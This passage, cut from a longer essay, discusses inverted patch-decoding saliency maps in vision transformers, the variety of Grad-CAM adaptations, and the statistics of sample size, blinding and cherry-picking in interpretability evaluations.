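| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | Inverted | 90.6% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | Inverted | not given |

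The classifiers ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S/16 are almost equally accurate, but their maps point in opposite directions. Of the 25 classifiers tested, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. All 26 models trained, like CLIP, to match images with text were inverted.

The architecture doesn't determine the direction. One ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet had an A of 98.7%. Another, trained with an optimiser that favours solutions robust to small changes in the weights, had an A of 6.4% and was slightly more accurate.

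Model size doesn't determine the result either. In the DeiT family, A was 4.1% for the tiny model, 1.4% for the small one and 92.2% for the base model. In the DINOv2 family, it was 96.7% for the small model, 63.5% for the large one and 75.6% for the giant one. A researcher who looked only at the DeiT models might conclude that size helps.

Schaffer and colleagues claim that, across 29 versions of CLIP, the inversion gets stronger with more training data and longer training. The trend is fairly clear for the B/16 models, where A fell from 13.8% with the least data and training to 2.2% with the most. It is much weaker in the other models. For the L/14 models trained on 400 million images, A was 6.1%, 5.2% and 7.7% as training got longer. The researchers attribute departures from the trend to runs with a different learning rate and batch size, but these three runs all used the usual settings.

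They also checked whether the inverted classifiers' maps were caused by the size of the numbers in each token. When a patch's score is negative, doubling every number in its token makes the score more negative without changing the token's direction. Cosine similarity ignores this scaling, and DeiT-S/16 still had an A of 1.3% when they used it.

### Animals and other objects

The result for DINOv2-L/14 differs between kinds of object, which the 63.5% figure doesn't show. Schaffer and colleagues split the images into animals and everything else and decoded the patches after each of the last two layers.

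| Images | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Inverted | Unexplainable |
| Non-animals | Unexplainable | Aligned |

A researcher who tested only animals at the second-to-last layer would report that the model's maps point at the background. Another who tested only vehicles and furniture at the last layer might report that they point at the object. Both could have drawn thousands of photographs at random within their chosen category, and both could be right about that category. The possibility of such conflicting reports is a good reason to report groups separately.

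The paper plots these groups without giving A for each one, but the overall average limits the possible values. If 40% of the images show animals and the labels in the table follow the usual thresholds, A would have to be between 33% and 59% for animals and between 67% and 84% for the rest for the last layer to average 63.5%.

The choice of layer needs a rule as well. For most models, Schaffer and colleagues used the second-to-last layer, because the last layer's patch tokens don't affect the output and training never adjusts them directly. DINOv2's head uses the average of the last layer's patch tokens along with the class token, so they used the last layer for that model. This convention is sensible, but using the second-to-last layer for every model would have given a different result for DINOv2-L/14.

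### What A leaves out

An image counts as aligned under A whether the object's average is higher by 0.001 or by 10, so A can hide large differences between classifiers. Background patches had cosine scores averaging 0.21 higher than object patches in DeiT-S/16, but only 0.05 higher in the inverted ViT-B/16. Their A values on the same scores were 1.3% and 8.4%, which makes the two classifiers look much more alike. Schaffer and colleagues also plot the two averages for every image, and these plots show the size of the gap.

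The label "unexplainable" can cover very different models. A model with an A of 50% might give object and background nearly equal scores on every image, or it might be strongly aligned on half of the images and strongly inverted on the other half. In the second case, the maps would contain plenty of information about where the object is. The thresholds are also arbitrary, and DINOv2-L/14 is only about three points below the threshold for aligned models.

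A also depends on the quality of the masks. If a photograph shows two dogs and the mask covers only one, the other dog raises the background average. A thin object such as a flagpole may not fill more than half of any patch, especially in models with 32×32 patches, which leaves no object patches to average. Even with perfect masks, A measures localisation, not faithfulness.

### The same task with different maps

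Schaffer and colleagues trained small vision transformers on artificial images to find out what influences the direction of the maps, and analysed the 430 that learned their task. Each image was a 20×20 square of random noise with an 8×8 object at a random position. Some models classified the object, and others learned to match it with a list of numbers that stood in for a caption.

The strongest influence was how much the object's pixels varied compared with the background's. Classifiers tended to be aligned when the object varied much less than the background and inverted when it varied much more. They were mostly unexplainable when the object and background varied by similar amounts. The matching models tended to be inverted at both extremes and aligned when the variation was similar.

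These were only tendencies. In one setup for the matching models, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model. A researcher who trained a single network could have reported any of these results.

The background noise in these images was independent of the object and gave no clue to the right answer, so an inverted map can't mean that the network found its evidence there. Self-attention probably explains the inversion. After several layers, a background token contains information from the object's tokens, and its position in the grid no longer shows where that information came from.

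The researchers also proved that a model can be optimal with any of the three kinds of map. In their toy task, an image is a row of N numbers. One number comes from an object and the rest are noise with mean 0 and variance σ². An object of a given class has mean μ and variance τ². For that class, the evidence from position n, whose value is zₙ, is

wₙ = exp(zₙ²/(2σ²) − (zₙ − μ)²/(2τ²))

The evidence from position i, wᵢ, is proportional to how many times more likely the value there is under the object's distribution than under the noise. The best possible classifier adds up the evidence from all positions, v = w₁ + … + w_N, and gives the class a score of log v + β, where β is a constant for the class.

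A transformer with one layer can do this exactly. Each patch token starts with its own evidence wₙ, and the class token starts with zero. Self-attention adds αv to every token, where α is a number set by the network's weights. The head then divides by α, takes the logarithm and adds β. The results are

class token: log v + β

patch n: log(v + wₙ/α) + β

The α cancels out for the class token, so the model's answer is the same whatever its value. It doesn't cancel out for the patches. Take an invented image with three patches, in which the object has evidence 6 and each background patch has evidence 1, so v is 8. Leaving out β, the scores are:

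| α | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log 8 = 2.08 | log 14 = 2.64 | log 9 = 2.20 |
| −1 | log 8 = 2.08 | log 2 = 0.69 | log 7 = 1.95 |
| 100 | log 8 = 2.08 | log 8.06 = 2.09 | log 8.01 = 2.08 |

The map is aligned when α = 1, inverted when α = −1, and almost flat when α = 100. The proof shows that, averaged over images, the map is aligned for every positive α and inverted for every α ≤ −1, provided the class differs from the noise. Training rewards only the answer, so it does not favor one value of α over another.

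This may be harder in practice than in the toy model, where patch tokens can take any form because nothing uses them after the self-attention step. In real models, the last layer still uses the patch tokens that Schaffer and colleagues usually decode. They repeated the measurement on the last layer of 43 models whose heads don't use the patch tokens, and every model kept its label. So real models have a consistent direction even where training doesn't directly require one, but the proof doesn't cover tokens that the model still uses. Nor can the proof be used to predict which direction a particular model will have.

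### Does an inverted map need repair?

Researchers had noticed CLIP's inverted maps several years earlier and treated them as a defect. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) attributed the inversion to the step that pools the patches into one summary of the image, and proposed a simple remedy, "reversed CLIP". In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) blamed self-attention, which they found was linking patches whose contents were unrelated. They attributed this to training that never specifies which region a caption describes.

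Unlike A, their measure accounts for the size of the difference. They stretch each map's values to run from 0 to 1, then subtract the background's average from the object's. Stretching has its own drawback, since it makes a nearly flat map look as contrasted as any other. For the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, the result was negative on all four datasets, between −0.17 and −0.23. For a ResNet-50 version, reversed CLIP's score was exactly the original's with the sign changed, as expected, since reversing swaps each map's high and low values.

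Li and colleagues made a more elaborate repair, changing how self-attention compares patches and running the new version on a parallel path through the network. On one dataset, this raised the contrast from −0.17 to 0.31. CLIP's accuracy at recognising objects didn't change, because its predictions still came from the original path. The repaired map therefore shows a calculation that the prediction never used. It is still useful for outlining objects, which the method did better than the competing methods Li and colleagues tested, but it is a poor basis for claims about why CLIP gave a certain answer.

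Other researchers still look for a cause they can remove. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) describes "lazy aggregation", in which a model stores information about the whole image in background patches, and changes the training to prevent it. *Beyond Classification* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, uses a simplified model to argue that training finds this solution easily because background patches look much the same in every image. This is compatible with the proof by Schaffer and colleagues, since training may often favor one of several equally good solutions. But it can't fully explain inverted maps, because ordinary classifiers also learn from one label per image, and most of them were aligned.

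The researchers who repair the maps assume that, in a working model, the patches on an object should match the object's name. They judge a repair by how well the new map fits the mask, so any change that produces the expected picture counts as an improvement. Schaffer and colleagues question that assumption, but they rely on high accuracy as evidence that the inverted classifiers aren't defective. High accuracy alone doesn't show this, as the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag demonstrated. Covering the background would be a more direct test.

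The inversion also depends on the explanation method. It appears in CLIP maps made with patch decoding and some other methods, but in the comparison by Li and colleagues, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation gave the same CLIP model a positive contrast on all four datasets.

### Over a hundred versions of Grad-CAM

Two papers that both report Grad-CAM maps for a vision transformer may have computed them differently. Grad-CAM needs the feature maps of a convolutional network, so anyone who applies it to a transformer has to choose a substitute. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 175 papers that did this. Only 26 (15%) justified their version or explicitly based it on an earlier adaptation. Another 101 cited only Grad-CAM methods designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited nothing on the subject.

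The missing details can change the map completely. Wall and colleagues took one ViT-B/16 and one photograph of a terrier, and varied the layer, the place within the layer and the tokens whose gradients set the weights. This gave 144 combinations of 12 layers, six places and two kinds of weighting, and they also included maps of raw attention. Some maps concentrated on the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Certain maps from the last layer were nearly blank, because the classification head uses only the class token there, so the gradients of the patch tokens vanish.

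A single photograph can show that the settings matter, but not how often they reverse a map. The audit covers a limited set of conferences and one journal, and it contains no accusation that any author chose settings by how the maps looked. But a researcher could select photographs by a strict rule, try dozens of settings on them and publish the map that highlights the dog. Readers would see randomly chosen images and a familiar method name, and couldn't tell that the researcher had picked the result by hand.

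Patch decoding involves fewer choices, but they still affect the numbers. For CLIP-B/16, A was 2.0% at the second-to-last layer and 14.3% at the last.

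## What a larger image set must show before a trend is believed

Some comparisons of explanation methods use only a few people and a few images. In *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020) trained a network to name the LEGO bricks in a photograph and compared two ways of explaining its answers. Ten participants answered ten questions each, and each question showed a photograph with its LIME and Grad-CAM maps and asked which map made them trust the network more. According to the abstract, 80% of respondents chose Grad-CAM.

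It isn't clear what the 80% counts. The abstract suggests eight people out of ten, but the results section says "on average", which suggests 80 of the 100 answers. If it was eight people, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of people who prefer Grad-CAM runs from 44% to 97%. Its two ends are the values of p that solve

lower end: P(X ≥ 8) = 0.025

upper end: P(X ≤ 8) = 0.025

where X is the number of people out of ten who choose Grad-CAM if each does so with probability p. The interval includes an even split. Ten coin tosses come out at least as lopsided as eight to two 11% of the time.

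The interval would narrow to between 71% and 87% if the figure meant 80 of 100 independent answers, but each person gave ten answers, so they weren't independent. If everyone had chosen Grad-CAM for the same eight photographs and LIME for the other two, the average would also be 80%, and the evidence would amount to ten photographs. Cian and colleagues do not explain in the paper how they chose the photographs. In a poster on the study, they call the comparison "rather informal" and warn that the result is not a general rule.

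The network also performed poorly. It got 84.7% of its yes-or-no labels right, but each photograph shows at most ten bricks from 85 types, so a program that always answered "absent" would be right at least 88% of the time. Training penalised a missed brick far more than a false alarm, which favoured naming too many. Participants did not see the network's answers. Their preference shows which maps made them trust the network more, although its accuracy justified little trust.

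### How many images are enough

Suppose a researcher draws ten photographs at random and finds no bad map among them. If the method fails on a share f of all images, the chance of ten good maps in a row is (1 − f)¹⁰, which is still 5% when f is 26%. The highest failure rate that n clean images leave open, at this 5% level, is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n for large n. With 300 clean images it is 1%.

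Trends are about differences, which are harder to establish. Take an invented claim that a large network's Grad-CAM maps have a localisation score 0.02 higher than a small network's. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the researcher needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) · s / d)²

images, where d is the difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two networks' scores on the same image. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If s is 0.15, a difference of 0.02 takes about 440 images. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

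With ten images, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.13. A t-test, which allows for the uncertainty about s in a small sample, raises that to about 0.15. Small samples also exaggerate the differences they detect. With ten images, the measured difference has to reach about 0.11 to count as significant, so if the true difference is 0.02, every significant result in the right direction is more than five times the true size.

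*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating the spread, s, in a pilot study and then adding a margin. A pilot is a much worse guide to the size of the effect, as *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), a study of language models' written reasoning, illustrates. In a pilot of 100 items, one model showed a gap of 8.8 percentage points with an interval from −1.5 to 19.1, which implied that about 400 items were needed. With 1,000 items, the gap was 7.4 points and clearly significant. For another model, the pilot gap of 3.8 points implied that about 1,800 items were needed, yet a run with 300 gave a gap of 6.0 points and p = .046. It is safer to base the number of images on the smallest difference that would matter than on the effect seen in a pilot.

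That difference also protects against the opposite mistake. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that a very small difference can be statistically significant in a large sample. With 10,000 images and s = 0.15, a difference of 0.003 is significant, though no user would notice it. The researcher should therefore report the interval as well as the p-value. With 440 images, a measured difference of 0.02 has an interval from 0.006 to 0.034, so the gain is probably real but may be tiny.

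The number of images needed also depends on the score. According to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), an interval 0.05 wide typically takes about 250 images for the average overlap between a predicted and a true outline, but about 1,000 for balanced accuracy, which counts every answer as right or wrong. A quarter of the outlining tasks needed fewer than 50. Small samples can also be defensible when only a large effect would be useful. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) used 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, which gave 80% power to detect only correlations of 0.50 or more. It argues that an automatic score has to correlate strongly with people's judgements before it can replace them.

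### Same images, several training runs

Both networks should explain the same images. Some photographs are easy for every method, and subtracting one score from the other on each photograph removes much of that variation. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ, then

s = σ · √(2(1 − ρ))

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares saliency methods in this way. The methods' average scores range from 66 to 86, with standard deviations of about 10 to 17 points. If the invented networks' scores have a standard deviation of 0.16, and two networks' scores on the same images have a correlation of 0.8, the researcher needs about 200 shared images to detect a difference of 0.02. With separate images for each network, the researcher needs about 1,000 per network.

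More images can't replace more training runs. In the chest X-ray comparison by Cedro and Chlebus, one network's average Grad-CAM score had a standard deviation of 0.05 between training runs. If two networks both vary that much and the researcher trains each k times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of at least

0.05 · √(2/k)

however many images the researcher uses. With three runs each, that is 0.04, twice the difference in question. Detecting 0.02 would take about 98 runs of each network. Few laboratories would pay for that, so a study with three runs should show the result of every run and limit its claim to large differences, or to the particular trained copies it tested.

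Evidence for a trend with network size must also cover enough sizes. If three networks don't really differ, their results will still rise with size by chance one time in six. With four networks the chance is one in 24, and with five it is one in 120.

Results by subgroup matter because an average can hide opposite results, as with the vision transformer whose maps found vehicles and furniture more reliably than animals. But a set that is large enough overall may have too few images in each subgroup. If researchers split 440 images into four equal groups, they can detect only differences of about 0.04 or more within each group. They should name the groups in the plan in advance and include enough images in each.

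The results should also include the worst cases. A method could raise the average score by 0.02 while its maps become useless for one image in fifty, and readers who saw only the average would miss those failures. Printing the lowest-scoring maps by a fixed rule, as Rao and colleagues did with their bottom 2%, lets readers see what failures look like.

### Dead fish and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which ran a great many tests without correcting for their number, found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, whose activations seemed to track whether film reviews were positive.

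Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. A researcher who tries four methods on five groups of images has already run twenty tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction deals with this if the researcher reports every test. For example, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 119 tests comparing results from 50 and 100 pairs of inputs. Five had p < .05, and any of them could have looked like a finding on its own, but chance would give about six, and none survived the correction.

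Correcting for the number of tests does not help when an effect is real but has nothing to do with what the network learned. "Dead Salmons" therefore recommends running the whole analysis on randomised networks as well. The researcher makes B random versions of the network, scores their maps in the same way, and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one. If that number is r, the p-value is

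p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised versions of the network, p is 1/21 (.048) if none of them matches the trained network and 2/21 (.095) if one does. The randomised versions need no training, and they are a stricter baseline than a random map because they still pass on the edges and shapes in the photograph.

A second measure guards against a score that rewards the wrong thing. In an example from *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026), a model wrongly called the relationship between a cow and a sheep in a picture symbiotic, when the right answer was competition. Its written explanation scored a perfect 1.00 for mentioning the relevant things in the picture, 0.48 for favouring its own answer over the alternatives, and 0.33 for making claims that the image supports. Someone who saw only the first score would have judged the explanation excellent. For saliency maps, a localisation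 score and a test that covers up the highlighted pixels make a reasonable pair, because they fail for different reasons.

People who score the maps should not know which method or network produced them, or they will tend to find the improvement they expect. Cian and colleagues did this part well. They hid the names of the methods, as well as the network's answers so that a right or wrong label couldn't sway the vote. To blind a comparison of network sizes, a colleague can replace the file names with random codes, print all maps in the same colours, and keep the key until every score is in. Blinding may not fully work, since anyone who knows the two methods can tell LIME's hard-edged patches from Grad-CAM's soft blobs. Researchers can check how well it worked by asking the scorers at the end to guess the source of each map.

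Automatic scoring needs some of the same care, because a person still decides whether a strange result is a bug and whether to rerun the program. That person should also work with coded names.

### Why ten thousand images can be worse than ten

A larger sample reduces only random error. If a selection rule shifts the average score by b, the expected squared error of the result is

b² + s²/n

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. More images shrink the second term and leave the first alone.

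A method might give good maps on 60% of all photographs but on 80% of those that the network classifies with high confidence. If a researcher tests only high-confidence photographs and eight of ten maps are good, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%, which still includes the true 60%. With 80 good maps out of 100, it runs from 71% to 87% and excludes 60%. With 8,000 out of 10,000, it runs from 79.2% to 80.8%, and the researcher is almost certain of a figure that is 20 points too high for photographs in general. The figure is correct for high-confidence photographs, so the researcher could avoid the error by limiting the claim to them.

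Adding images also cannot separate two features that always occur together. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training examples contain only male doctors, and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that responds to all of them may represent "doctor" or "male", and more examples of the same kind cannot show which. Similarly, if every horse photograph in a collection carried a copyright tag, even a million of them could not show whether a classifier was detecting the horse or the tag. The researcher needs a few images of a different kind, such as horses without tags.

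A selection rule written in advance can still be biased. An easy check is to draw 200 extra photographs without the filter and report their scores next to the main result. If the two differ widely, the filter accounts for part of the result.

The plan should also fix the number of images. If a researcher tests after every 100 images and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive by 500 images is 14% rather than 5%.

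### Settings and runs that nobody reports

Even with fixed images, the researcher can tune the evaluation. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström did this deliberately in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They used a faithfulness test like Binder and colleagues' blurring test, in which a map does better if the class score falls quickly. The user must choose how many pixels to replace at a time, what to replace them with, and whether to rescale the map first. Wickstrøm and colleagues collected options common in other papers, which gave 18 combinations per dataset.

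Changing only the replacement changed which method had the best (lowest) score on a random sample of 1,000 handwritten digits. KernelSHAP estimates how much each part of an image contributes by removing parts in many combinations.

| Method | Pixels replaced by uniform noise | Pixels replaced by blur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
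| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

On 500 small chest X-rays, the researchers found settings that made each of the three methods score best. Some of these wins were narrow, such as KernelSHAP's over the plain gradient by 19.55 to 19.95, which shouldn't be believed without a confidence interval. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the plain gradient stayed ahead whichever method they tried to favour, so the choice of settings doesn't always determine which method wins.

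Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder for a method to rank first because of one lucky setting, but it takes far more computing time, and someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable. They also note that localisation scores usually have one setting or none, so there is less to tune. That is an advantage, but the explanation method has settings of its own, as the 144 versions of Grad-CAM on one photograph of a terrier showed.

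*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an outsider can detect cherry-picking after the fact. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's answer. In the paper's example, the provider of the explanation tells a rejected loan applicant that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He does not mention a simpler explanation, that she would have succeeded if she were a man. The paper defines an explanation as cherry-picked if the provider's stated procedure could have produced another that ranks higher by the provider's own criterion.

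In their experiments on census records, a provider secretly avoided any explanation that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to choose the explanation with the fewest changes. On the first ten people, an auditor who reran the whole procedure would have found nothing wrong. Among the first 100, eight explanations were worse than the best available one and gave the provider away. So a larger sample helped. (If 8% of cases reveal the selection, ten random cases miss it 43% of the time.)

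But that auditor had all the code and knew every random seed, the starting number that determines a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds and compared averages over 500 people. In 25 of 100 pairs of runs, the restricted procedure needed fewer changes than the honest one, so by that measure cherry-picking made the explanations look better. They conclude that variation between seeds often exceeds the effect of the selection, which makes cherry-picking practically impossible to detect from quality scores.

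The experiments used tabular data, and image researchers have fewer sensitive facts to hide. Still, LIME and SmoothGrad also depend on random numbers, so a researcher can run them with many seeds and report only one result. Rerunning the published code shows that the stated procedure can produce that result, but not how many other runs the researcher discarded.

Hinns and colleagues therefore favor rules set in advance, including sets of seeds declared by the provider. A dated plan offers less protection when the images and networks are public, because a researcher can run everything before writing it. Taking the seed from a public lottery draw held after the plan appears partly addresses this problem, though the researcher could still have tuned the filters and settings using other seeds.

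### Too many maps to look at

A large image set solves the problem of hand-picking, but people stop looking at individual explanations. Hossain and colleagues interviewed nine researchers and practitioners who work with AI models. One said that currently "we do not inspect every example", and called the usual alternative of sampling a few "not very satisfactory". Several wanted to see the distribution of scores first and then examples from it.

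In response, Hossain and colleagues built ExCritique, a tool that displays the distributions of three quality scores for written explanations of a model's answers about images. Users select a range on each score, such as high on one and low on another, and open the cases that remain. In a study, 16 participants found an average of 2.44 possible problems in ten minutes with ExCritique, compared with 1.69 in a spreadsheet-style version with the same information (p = .04). The interval for the gain ran from 0.04 to 1.47, so the gain could be almost nothing. The participants decided what counted as a problem, and nobody independently checked their judgments.

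They opened about six examples in those ten minutes, though they were also thinking aloud, which slows people down. At that speed, going through 1,000 explanations would take about 27 hours. A person can't read a whole test set this way, but two hours would cover about 75 cases. The researcher could draw 50 at random and the other 25 from the lowest-scoring explanations. The random cases are included because filtering by score alone would miss explanations that the score wrongly rates as good.

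### Claims that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos begin with a step that comes before sample size, which is stating a claim that an experiment could refute. Their example is the idea that some neurons matter because they respond to one particular feature. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function can't be refuted, because the meaning of "foundation" is unclear. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some would prove little. A better version predicts that accuracy will drop when researchers switch those neurons off. The strongest version predicts that, on images that contain the feature, the drop will grow with the neuron's selectivity. It also includes a comparison with a rival idea about combinations of neurons.

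"Larger networks give better explanations" is a vague claim. A testable version might predict that, in each of three network families, the largest network's Grad-CAM maps will score at least 0.02 higher than the smallest network's on the same 440 random photographs. The larger networks might score higher only because their finer grid lets their maps fit the object more closely. If so, much of the gain should remain after the researcher randomises the weights.

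"Dead Salmons" adds ways to decide whether such a prediction has failed, mainly random networks, intervals and an explicit statement of what the claim covers. It gives some evidence that this helps. For probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, comparison with randomised networks removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The paper also warns that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, and tighter intervals won't distinguish between them. The researcher then has to ask a different question, usually one that can be answered by changing something inside the network or the image.

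The first of the two demands must be a claim that can fail, since no number of images can test a claim that predicts nothing. But even a precise prediction will mostly produce noise if it is tested on ten photographs. Lee and colleagues find that methods that intervene on a network come closer than heat maps to the standard set by Leavitt and Morcos, but often fall short because the same intervention affects several behaviours at once or works on one input but not on a similar one.

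These demands shouldn't apply to exploratory work. A researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for should browse, follow odd cases and pick the most striking images. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step, and "Dead Salmons" explicitly exempts work that generates hypotheses. The problem comes when the researcher uses those images as evidence for the idea they inspired, because they are certain to agree with it. A researcher can avoid this by dividing the collection at random before looking at any of it. For example, they could set aside 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for browsing and leave the other 45,000 unopened until they have written down the claim and the test.
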